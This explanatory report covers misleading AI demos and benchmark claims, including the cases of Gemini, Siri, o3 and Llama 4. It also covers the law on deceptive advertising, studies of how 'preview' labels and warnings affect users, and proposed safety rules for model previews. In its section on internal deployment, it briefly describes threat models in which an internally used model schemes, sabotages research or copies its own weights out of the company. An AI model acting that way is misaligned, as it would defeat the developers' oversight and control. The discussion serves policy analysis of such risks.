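Google also disclosed some of the editing with the video. The law firm Kelley Drye reports that a line at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout". In the description below the video, which viewers had to expand, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, and linked to the blog post.

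The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for American advertising, investigated whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. During the inquiry, Google agreed to remove the standalone video from search results and show it only alongside the blog post. NAD was satisfied that the two together would not mislead people and closed the case without further analysis. This helped later viewers, but not those who had already watched the video without reading the explanation.

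### Apple's unfinished Siri

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence, including a version of Siri that would understand what was on the user's screen, draw on personal information and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple advertised the features with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it announced that the Siri upgrade would be delayed. Buyers soon filed a lawsuit in California (Axios, *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*, 2025).

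Apple's website used the heading "Available Now" above a list of features, some of which arrived in software updates between October 2024 and March 2025. In April 2025, the National Advertising Division (NAD) found that Apple could not support the heading when it first used it, and that the footnotes and small print were not clear enough, or close enough to the heading, to correct it (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). Apple disagreed with these findings but said it would follow NAD's recommendations.

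NAD made no finding on the delayed Siri features. It did not review those claims because Apple changed its publicity and permanently withdrew a video called "More Personal Siri" during the inquiry. Some reporting does not make this clear. An AFP story carried by CTV News, for example, said NAD had concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was available.

In the consumer lawsuit, the buyers alleged that Apple had promoted abilities that "did not exist at the time" and that they had paid more for their phones as a result. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains how the buyers' lawyers estimated the loss. They used a consumer survey to attribute 5.5% of the phone's price to the Siri advertising. At an average price of about $1,110, that is $61 per phone, or about $2.26 billion for 37 million phones.

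Apple agreed in May 2026 to settle for $250 million, about 11% of that estimate, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers all iPhone 16 models and some iPhone 15 models bought between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Buyers would receive $25 to $95, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026). Even at $25 each, the money would run out after 10 million phones, so the range seems to be based on most buyers not claiming.

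Some headlines in July 2026, including the one on Miller's *Apple Siri settlement* (2026), announced that a judge had approved the settlement over Apple's Siri delay. The approval was only preliminary, as MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026) specified.

The settlement left Apple's main legal arguments untested. Apple said it had disclosed that the features would arrive over time, that it had delivered some of them, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. It also argued that buyers no longer have a loss once the advertised feature arrives, citing a 2013 case in which Hewlett-Packard had fixed a product with a software update. That argument is reasonable for a delay of a few weeks but much weaker for one that lasts much of a phone's useful life, since the update doesn't make up for the years the buyer went without the feature.

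Apple also faces a shareholder lawsuit led by South Korea's National Pension Service. According to *Apple, Inc*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Kessler Topaz, the shareholders allege that Apple barely had a working prototype of the new Siri when it announced the upgrade, and that its video demonstrations were mock-ups of technology that did not exist. If the shareholders can prove this, Apple would have a hard time presenting the announcement as an honest forecast that went wrong.

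The lawsuit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about whether it was obeying a court order on its App Store, which makes it harder to tell how much of any loss came from Siri. Apple asked the court in February 2026 to dismiss the case. It called the claim that fraud had caused the falls in its share price a "massive and unsupported leap", as quoted by Firstpost. Both sides have finished their written arguments on that request, and no ruling appears to be public.

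### Scores from a different version

OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. The non-profit ARC Prize had tested an early version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that the model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

The released model did much worse. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score.

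OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version. The December version handled only text, while the released one could also interpret images and was tuned for chat and other products. The released model also had less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on the test. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop in score.

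ARC Prize had verified the December scores, but they were a poor guide to what customers would get. People who had read in December that "o3" scored 88% could easily assume that the score applied to the o3 they paid for in April.

A similar difference appeared on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI had announced a score above 25%, but Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, measured about 10% for the released model. The comparison is less clear than the one on ARC-AGI-1 because Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems.

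OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Readers would have wanted to know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test, though the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

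When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's performance relative to its cost, citing a score of 1417 on the comparison site Arena. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta attributed that score to "an experimental chat version". The public could download Maverick but not the chat version.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the result. In these, the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Arena ranked the released model well below the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported.

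Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a later interview quoted by The Decoder that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun was leaving Meta on bad terms, but the public comparisons support the account of what happened on Arena.

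### Private testing on Arena

A developer can also get a misleading score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of 2 million comparisons made between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a sample of about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to identify unnamed models.

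In that sample, Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 private models. Meta's total was 43 with Arena's separate image leaderboard included.

Publishing the best of several scores creates a bias even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some will be too high by chance and others too low. The highest is likely to be one of the lucky ones. If ŝ₁ to ŝₙ are the measured scores of *n* equally good variants, then for any two or more of them

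E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ)] > E[ŝ₁],

where E means the average over many repetitions. Arena's ranking method assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate, and choosing the highest breaks this assumption.

The size of the bias depends on how much the scores vary. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If this is the usual 95% margin, chance alone would add about 17 points to the best score among 10 identical variants and about 22 to the best among 27.

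The study's simulations produced larger effects, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 from testing 20 in another. These can't both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more variants should increase the gain.

Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect would disappear as new votes came in. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not show a real difference. That is true, but it does not address the researchers' main point that a developer who sees both scores can publish the higher one, even if the difference is due to chance.

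Gains can be large when the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models scoring between them. Arena argues that helping a developer find its best version is a benefit. In such cases the higher score may reflect a model that voters prefer, though that model may not be better at other work.

Private testing also gives developers data. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions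 and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train for Arena's kind of question, but it does not show how far a model would rise on Arena itself.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew these tests were possible. Arena said it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Some small laboratories may not have known about the policy, but Arena's reply weakens the charge of secrecy.

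The researchers recommended that Arena permanently publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. Willison was disappointed that Arena's initial response did not address selective publication. The promise would reduce the part of the bias due to chance, but readers still wouldn't see the rejected scores.

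### American law on deceptive claims

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it does not need to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A video of a product or feature that does not exist yet can meet this test, for example if it persuades people to buy a phone for the promised feature.

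The leading case on staged demonstrations is *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1965. The company's television advertisements seemed to show its shaving cream softening sandpaper so that a razor could shave it clean immediately. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The Court ruled that the hidden substitution was deceptive even if a razor could shave real sandpaper with the cream, because viewers thought they were seeing the proof themselves. It distinguished this from harmless props, such as mashed potato used in place of ice cream under hot studio lights.

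The same reasoning could apply to AI demos. If a video appears to prove that a model can respond to live events, the company cannot defend hidden editing merely by showing that the model reached the same answers another way. A mock-up that only illustrates an app's planned design is more like the mashed potato, provided viewers don't take it as evidence that the app works.

The FTC has brought or resolved more than a dozen AI-related cases since late 2024, according to Loeb & Loeb. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its service. A final order in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify subscribers. Workado advertised that its software could identify AI-written text with over 98% accuracy, but testing found 53%. In March 2026, the makers of Air AI, a product that was supposed to replace customer-service staff,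 accepted an $18 million judgment.

The case against Evolv Technologies is the most relevant to selective test scores. Evolv sells AI scanners meant to detect weapons. The FTC said the company had not disclosed that it had helped design an outside test of the scanners and had removed negative findings from the report. The November 2024 settlement required Evolv to let some customers cancel their contracts. An AI developer that advertises its best Arena score without mentioning 26 others does something similar, though Evolv's omissions concerned safety equipment and Arena's rules permit unpublished tests.

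In December 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool accused of helping people produce fake reviews. That order concerned what customers might do with the tool, so the reversal offers little protection to companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. But the cases Loeb & Loeb list all involve products or services on sale, so it is less certain how the FTC would treat a misleading score for an unreleased research model.

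Securities law protects investors, who can lose money on a false claim even if they never use the product. The main anti-fraud provision, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, covers false or misleading statements connected with buying or selling securities. Shareholders who sue must show that a statement was false and important, that the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The last requirement is central to Apple's defence, because a share price can fall for many reasons.

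The Securities and Exchange Commission can act without waiting for shareholders. In March 2024 it charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misrepresenting how they used AI. Both firms settled, paying a combined $400,000 in penalties, so no court ruled on how much exaggeration the law allows.

### Europe and advertising self-regulation

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers advertising before, during and after a sale. To be misleading, a claim must be false or be presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if each statement is correct. It must also be likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. The directive expressly includes claims about a product's availability, so an unqualified "Available Now" above unfinished features would be a strong candidate for a misleading claim.

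In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that false advertising could be unfair even if the company had been careful. An Austrian travel company had advertised that certain hotels were available exclusively through it. The hotels had promised this but broke their agreements. By analogy, a marketing department could be responsible for a false claim about an AI feature even if engineers had assured it that the feature was ready.

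The United Kingdom has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The British and EU rules both protect consumers, while separate rules cover misleading advertising to businesses.

These laws are much broader than AI-specific rules. California's SB 53 would not cover the Siri advertisements because they made no claim about catastrophic risk or safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act treats promotional material mainly as evidence of a system's intended purpose.

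NAD can act faster than a court because it needs only the company's cooperation. It cannot impose fines, and its recommendations are not binding, but they can still have legal consequences. In Apple's case, the buyers' lawyers quoted NAD's findings in an amended complaint. A company that withdraws a questionable video early may avoid an adverse finding, as Google did, but the withdrawal may become evidence in a lawsuit.

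### The companies' defences

Companies often rely on a disclaimer, which is a good defence if people notice it and it corrects the particular belief that the advertisement creates. With the disclaimer "Sequences shortened throughout", Google told viewers that it had cut the video, but not that the model had received still images instead of live video. Meta disclosed that an experimental version had earned its Arena score, but did so while praising the released model, so readers had to know what "experimental chat version" meant to realise that the score belonged to a different version. Meta could have prevented most of the confusion by adding that the experimental version was not available to download.

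A company may also argue that it made an honest forecast. Software projects often run late, and the law would discourage useful announcements if it treated every missed date as deception. US securities law therefore protects many forward-looking statements by public companies when they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The defence depends on what the company knew at the time and whether it presented the claim as a forecast. It does not fit Tesla's video, because the video's text described the present. For Siri, the main factual dispute is whether Apple had good reason to expect the features in autumn 2024.

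Research results are easier to defend when the company isn't offering them as a product. A lab can give other researchers useful information by reporting a surprising score long before it has anything to sell, and banning such reports would make AI progress harder to follow. ARC Prize's original account of o3 disclosed that there was a large difference in computing power and that OpenAI had trained the model on the test's public examples. In April 2025, ARC Prize added a notice that the released model was different.

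OpenAI weakened this defence by using the name o3 for both models. A separate name for the December version would have made it clearer that its scores did not describe the product. ARC Prize now calls that version "o3-preview".

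## Experiments and surveys on how labels and demos change what people believe

A company that relies on a disclaimer or a preview label assumes that people notice it, believe it and act on it. No published experiment appears to have tested this assumption for the words "beta", "preview" or "experimental" on an AI product. The closest evidence comes from studies of fake AI systems, chatbot warnings and the names of driver-assistance systems.

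In these studies, people were more confident in a system and less careful with it when its name and publicity stressed its abilities rather than its limits. General warnings had weaker effects. Some made people trust a chatbot slightly less but did not clearly make them less likely to follow its advice.

### Names for driver-assistance systems

In 2018 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five systems that steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. Interviewers gave each person two of the five system names at random, without the car brands or any description, and asked which activities would be safe while using each system. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for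 each of the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so the gap is roughly three times the margin of error.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, found that "Autopilot" had the highest share of respondents who thought each activity in the survey was safe, though its lead was not always clear. IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) shows that 37% thought they could safely keep their feet away from the pedals with "Autopilot", the same share as with Cadillac's "Super Cruise".

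The survey measured opinions about a word, and few of the drivers had used such a system. Many may have recognised "Autopilot" from news about Tesla, so the result may partly reflect the product's reputation. The problem extends beyond brand names to general terms. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 such terms by how much of the driving each seemed to leave to the car, and several ratings did not match the terms' technical definitions.

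A name is also only one influence on behaviour. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* surveyed 604 people who regularly used Autopilot, Super Cruise or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were especially likely to report taking their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so its design probably mattered more than its name.

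### A road test of names and demos

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested names and demos with 90 drivers who had never used such a system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its abilities, and half about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits. Both names referred to Super Cruise, and both sets of materials contained the same safety information and nothing false. Each driver read a printed guide, watched a video, or rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system. All of them then drove the car for about 31 miles.

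| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars beside it | 44% | 84% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake control when the system switched off | 23% | 6% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

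Before the drive, researchers described eight situations, and for each one the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision by itself. The car probably would not have done so in most of them. Yet 88 of the 90 drivers knew they had to watch the road at all times. Users who can repeat a disclaimer correctly may therefore still overestimate the system.

The live demo affected drivers' behaviour more than their stated beliefs. Drivers who saw it kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the guide and 49% for those who watched the video. The demo group was also the least likely to retake control within four seconds. Even an honest demo that explains a system's limits can make people less careful. But this demo was a ride in a working car. The video, which is more like an AI company's launch material, did not have the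 same effect.

The study can't show how much the name mattered, because the wording, pictures and tone changed along with it. It also had no neutral group, so "AutonoDrive" may have raised drivers' confidence or "DriveAssist" may have lowered it. The second possibility would be encouraging for cautious labels. A researcher sat beside each driver and sometimes told them to take the wheel, which makes the response times less reliable. There was no statistically significant difference between the two names in whether drivers retook control within four seconds.

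Using the system did not correct the drivers' mistakes. After the drive, the DriveAssist group was more confident in five of the eight collision situations, although the drive had rarely tested such beliefs. Singer and Jenness contrast this with a 2013 simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people received different descriptions of a cruise-control system. Over three drives, their beliefs became more accurate, and those whose description had left out the system's problems ended up trusting it least. In a later study, 15 drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never experienced. Users of an AI preview may likewise discover common faults through use but forget a warning about a rare one, even if the rare fault is more dangerous.

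### Expectations of AI

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues tested whether AI has a placebo effect. They told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but there was no AI and the difficulty never changed.

Their first experiment compared three groups, with 255 people in the analysis. Those who thought the AI was responding to their mistakes expected to do better than people without AI (a fairly small correlation of 0.24). Those who thought it was reading their stress through a webcam did not expect to do significantly better. In the second experiment, 75 people did the puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI. They expected to solve 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They solved about 61% either way, but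 afterwards still rated their performance with the AI more highly.

When a company reports that early users liked a preview of a new model, that feedback warrants caution because their ratings may partly reflect what the announcement led them to expect.

Kosch and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the people in each experiment for failing to correctly answer three multiple-choice questions about the instructions, but a company can't exclude users who don't read its label.

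Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing a "beta" label in *AI enhances our performance*. They told 33 people that an AI system was new, untested, "unreliable" and "risky", and that it had made earlier users perform worse. They told another 31 that it was "cutting-edge" and reliable. Everyone then identified letters that flashed on a screen, but there was no AI. Across both groups, people estimated, before or after the task, that they got 142 of 200 answers right with the AI and 130 without it.

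The laboratory data do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that people's optimism about AI withstands negative descriptions. People who had read the negative description rated the AI's overall performance about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. The margin of error ran from a full point lower to slightly higher, so the description may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm. Only 27 of the 64 people fully believed that the AI existed.

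A follow-up with 90 people online gives better evidence on how to present a warning. Everyone read the negative description, but 46 had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those 46 expected the AI to give them only about three extra correct answers out of 200, while the others expected 20. Both groups still expected to do better overall with the AI. Making people show that they understood the warning therefore reduced their optimism, but few preview labels include such a check.

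### Warnings in chatbots

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also stated that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

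The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but this did not lead to a similar change in what people took from its advice. The warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the conflict. The trial could not rule out a small benefit, since its margin of error for how sure people were extended to about 0.2 standard deviations.

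Warnings may work better on questions with a right answer, but they can also put people off good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people logic questions from a law-school entrance test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. The researchers added a disclaimer to some of the advice, highlighted uncertain words in some, and rewrote some so that people had to work out the answer themselves.

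With these measures, people followed bad advice less often, but in general they also followed good advice less often. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Everyone had tried each question before seeing the advice, so they may have been more alert than someone who asks a chatbot first.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), another randomised trial, tested that common warning on medical students making diagnoses. The warning did not change how much they followed ChatGPT's advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review comparing 18 studies. The review found that general warnings had the "weakest and most mixed effects". Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people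 find errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also helped, probably because they made answers easier to check.

Asking people whether a warning influenced them is not enough to measure its effect. In a small exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate the influence of disclaimers from 1 to 5. Bold disclaimers scored 3.40 on average, but the average was still 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

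### What a regulator can assume

Nobody seems to have tested whether the word "preview" makes people more careful, so a regulator can't assume that it does or that it doesn't. But "preview" gives users less information than most of the warnings in these studies, because it does not identify a fault or tell them what to check. It may even attract people by suggesting that a product is new and exclusive.

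The strongest reason for doubt is that a banner describing the chatbot's exact fault did not reliably reduce its influence. That result may not apply to every fault. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings of being understood, which a warning does not remove. A warning about invented references could work better, because users can look them up.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a visible sign on unfinished software, but the sign does not specify which faults users should expect. A sign can give fair notice, and a label can warn programmers that a model may change, but neither is a good reason to omit other safeguards.

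There is better evidence for restricting names and demos that exaggerate a system's abilities. The road test found differences in behaviour even though every driver had received accurate safety information, so a company can't assume that accurate small print will correct a misleading impression. This evidence is about users, and investors may react differently to an announcement.

### An experiment that would settle the question

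A developer could test labels during a real preview by randomly dividing new users into five groups. The first would see no label, the second the word "preview", the third a general warning that the system makes mistakes, and the fourth a notice describing a known fault. The fifth would see the same notice as the fourth but have to answer a question about it before starting. Within each group, half the users would first watch an edited launch video and the other half an unedited recording of the same tasks.

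The users would agree to join a study without knowing which label it tested. Over several weeks, the researchers would put harmless errors, some common and some rare, in a known share of the answers and correct them afterwards. They would record how often users checked an answer, followed a wrong one or rejected a right one.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

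n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 requires about 700 people per group, the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. An effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570, or nearly 8,000 people for all five groups. A preview the size of Microsoft's for Bing chat would easily provide enough users.

If people who saw "preview" followed as many wrong answers as people who saw no label, regulators should not count the word as a safeguard. If the label led people to reject more wrong answers but also an equal number of additional right ones, it would have made them use the system less without helping them judge its answers. The label would have helped only if people rejected more wrong answers and still accepted right ones. Because a developer would benefit from that result, it should publish the study plan in advance and let outside researchers analyse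 the data.

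## Proposed rules for previews and demos, tested on six cases

If a label such as "preview" doesn't reliably make people careful, something better than the label should determine when safety duties begin. Campaigners and researchers have suggested starting these duties when outsiders get access, when a model becomes dangerous, or in steps as access widens. Lawmakers could also exempt genuine tests and require companies to disclose how they produced a demo.

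None of these five rules gives a sensible answer in all six common cases below. An access rule works best for most previews, but it needs an exception for safety testers and doesn't cover models that only staff use. Only a disclosure rule deals with a misleading video.

### Starting duties when outsiders get access

The simplest rule is that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed", whatever the company calls it. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), a call for a demonstration in London that June, asks Google to accept this rule. Nolan reported that British lawmakers repeated the demand in their August letter.

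The best argument for an access rule is that anyone can check it. Outsiders can record the day a model appears in an app, but only the company knows what it hoped to learn from the release or how its tests went. Under this rule, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been due on 25 March 2025, even though Google called the model "experimental".

PauseAI's wording covers only public access, so it would not apply to a preview limited to partners. A stricter version would count access by any outsider, which can change the card's due date considerably. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. But Mosk (2026) writes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the launch partners were already using it in March. If the partners were doing their own security work and not just evaluating the model, the card was at least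 a week late under the stricter rule.

The stricter version could also discourage outside safety testing, because a company could delay its report by giving outside experts access later or not at all. Those experts already get little time. According to miclchen, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. An exception for evaluators under contract, like the one in California's law, solves most of this problem.

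A deadline on the first day of access might also make companies rush their own tests. An extra month would help, but more than a million people joined the Bing chat preview in two weeks. Splitting the report would be better. The company must already have the results that persuaded it to open the preview, so it can publish those immediately and add results from slower studies later.

A more serious weakness of the access rule is that it rewards secrecy. A company that shares a model with 20 hospitals has to publish a report, but a competitor that uses a more dangerous model only internally does not.

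### Starting duties when a model becomes dangerous

A capability rule removes that advantage by starting the duties when a model reaches a danger threshold, whoever is using it. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test their most advanced models before staff begin using them, particularly for scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend). If a model crossed a "tripwire" set in advance, the company would apply the safeguards it had promised. An internal team would run the tests, and a separate board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether staff may use the model.

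METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives the main reason for acting this early. A model used internally could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, and testing it just before public release would be too late to prevent that. Governments already require strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone uses the results.

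Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more permissions than public ones. Staff may use a version that complies with any request, or let a model change the company's code and start training runs. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

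It is hard to find out that a model has crossed the threshold. People notice when a chatbot opens to the public, but outsiders have no similar way to notice internal use. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish that a company is covered, but can't demand that information until they have established it. Kwon and Casper therefore consider whistleblower protection essential.

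*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards. Many companies leave no margin for errors in their tests.

Kwon and Casper discuss two alternatives to danger thresholds without endorsing either. Duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work or connects it to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the right systems, but regulators would depend on what companies tell them. Duties could instead begin once the company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that staff use heavily and miss a dangerous one they rarely use.

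Any rule that requires a new assessment when a model changes could create a lot of paperwork, because developers may retrain a model every day. Letting the company decide which changes matter avoids this, but many small changes could then add up to a very different model without a new report.

Naming the events that require a new assessment would help. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives two good examples: adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. Correcting a model's tone would not require a new assessment.

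### Increasing duties as access widens

The access and capability rules each take effect at a single point. Graduated duties would instead increase with the number of users and what they can do. The idea draws on Solaiman's six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Greater openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit a system but harder for the developer to control the risks.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why a hosted model could justify lighter duties than a downloadable one. A model is both a tool that people can use and information that they can copy. A developer that hosts the model can let people use it without giving them a copy. This approach, which Shevlane calls structured access, combines controls on use, such as vetting users or blocking some requests, with controls that stop users from altering or copying the model to get around those limits. The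 developer can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

Sharing only part of the information doesn't achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the full chatbot and get the same offensive answers.

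A graduated law might require only a contract and security checks for ten testers, a short report for 100 partners, and a full report for a public app. The heaviest duties would apply before a company published a model's weights, because it could not take them back. Weights can leak even if the company hosts the model first. Solaiman records that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

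The Partnership on AI's guidance already works somewhat like this, though it is voluntary. A developer chooses one of three capability levels and one of four release types, then receives a list of recommended practices. In a phased rollout, the developer returns to the guidance as its plans progress. For the most capable hosted models, Partnership on AI (2024) recommends limited, experimental releases before full deployment, but calls this an "emerging and less-explored guardrail". The release types do not depend on the number of users, so an API preview for 20 partners and a free chatbot for millions both fall under "restricted" access.

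Someone would also have to decide who belongs in each tier. If developers decide, they gain considerable power over who benefits from AI. Shevlane accepts that governments could regulate these decisions, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators run the tiers themselves, sorting users by whether they want to learn, explore or do frontier work. Regulators would then need staff to vet users, and delays could keep out people with urgent, legitimate needs.

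### Whether safety duties would delay defenders

The harm from delay is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers can use the same model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. An AI developer first decides who gets a new model and when. A defender then races to fix flaws before an attacker can exploit them. The defender must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once it is public, and build a working exploit.

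After a patch ships, the damage from an exploit in each round of the game is

d × (1 − min(1, ρt)),

where d is the damage when nobody has the patch, ρ is the share of users who install it each round, and t is the number of rounds since it shipped. Suppose a round is a week and a tenth of users install the patch each week. An attacker whose exploit is ready on the day the patch ships can do damage worth 5.5d in total, but one who needs five more weeks can do only 1.5d.

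Releasing the model to everyone at once helps both attackers and defenders but leaves the attacker's shorter route intact, and withholding it from both gives neither an advantage. Landolt and colleagues find that the defender does best when it gets the model first, and this holds across their range of estimates. A panel of language models supplied those estimates, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The result also depends on keeping attackers out of the preview, and Anthropic reportedly failed to keep outsiders out of Mythos Preview.

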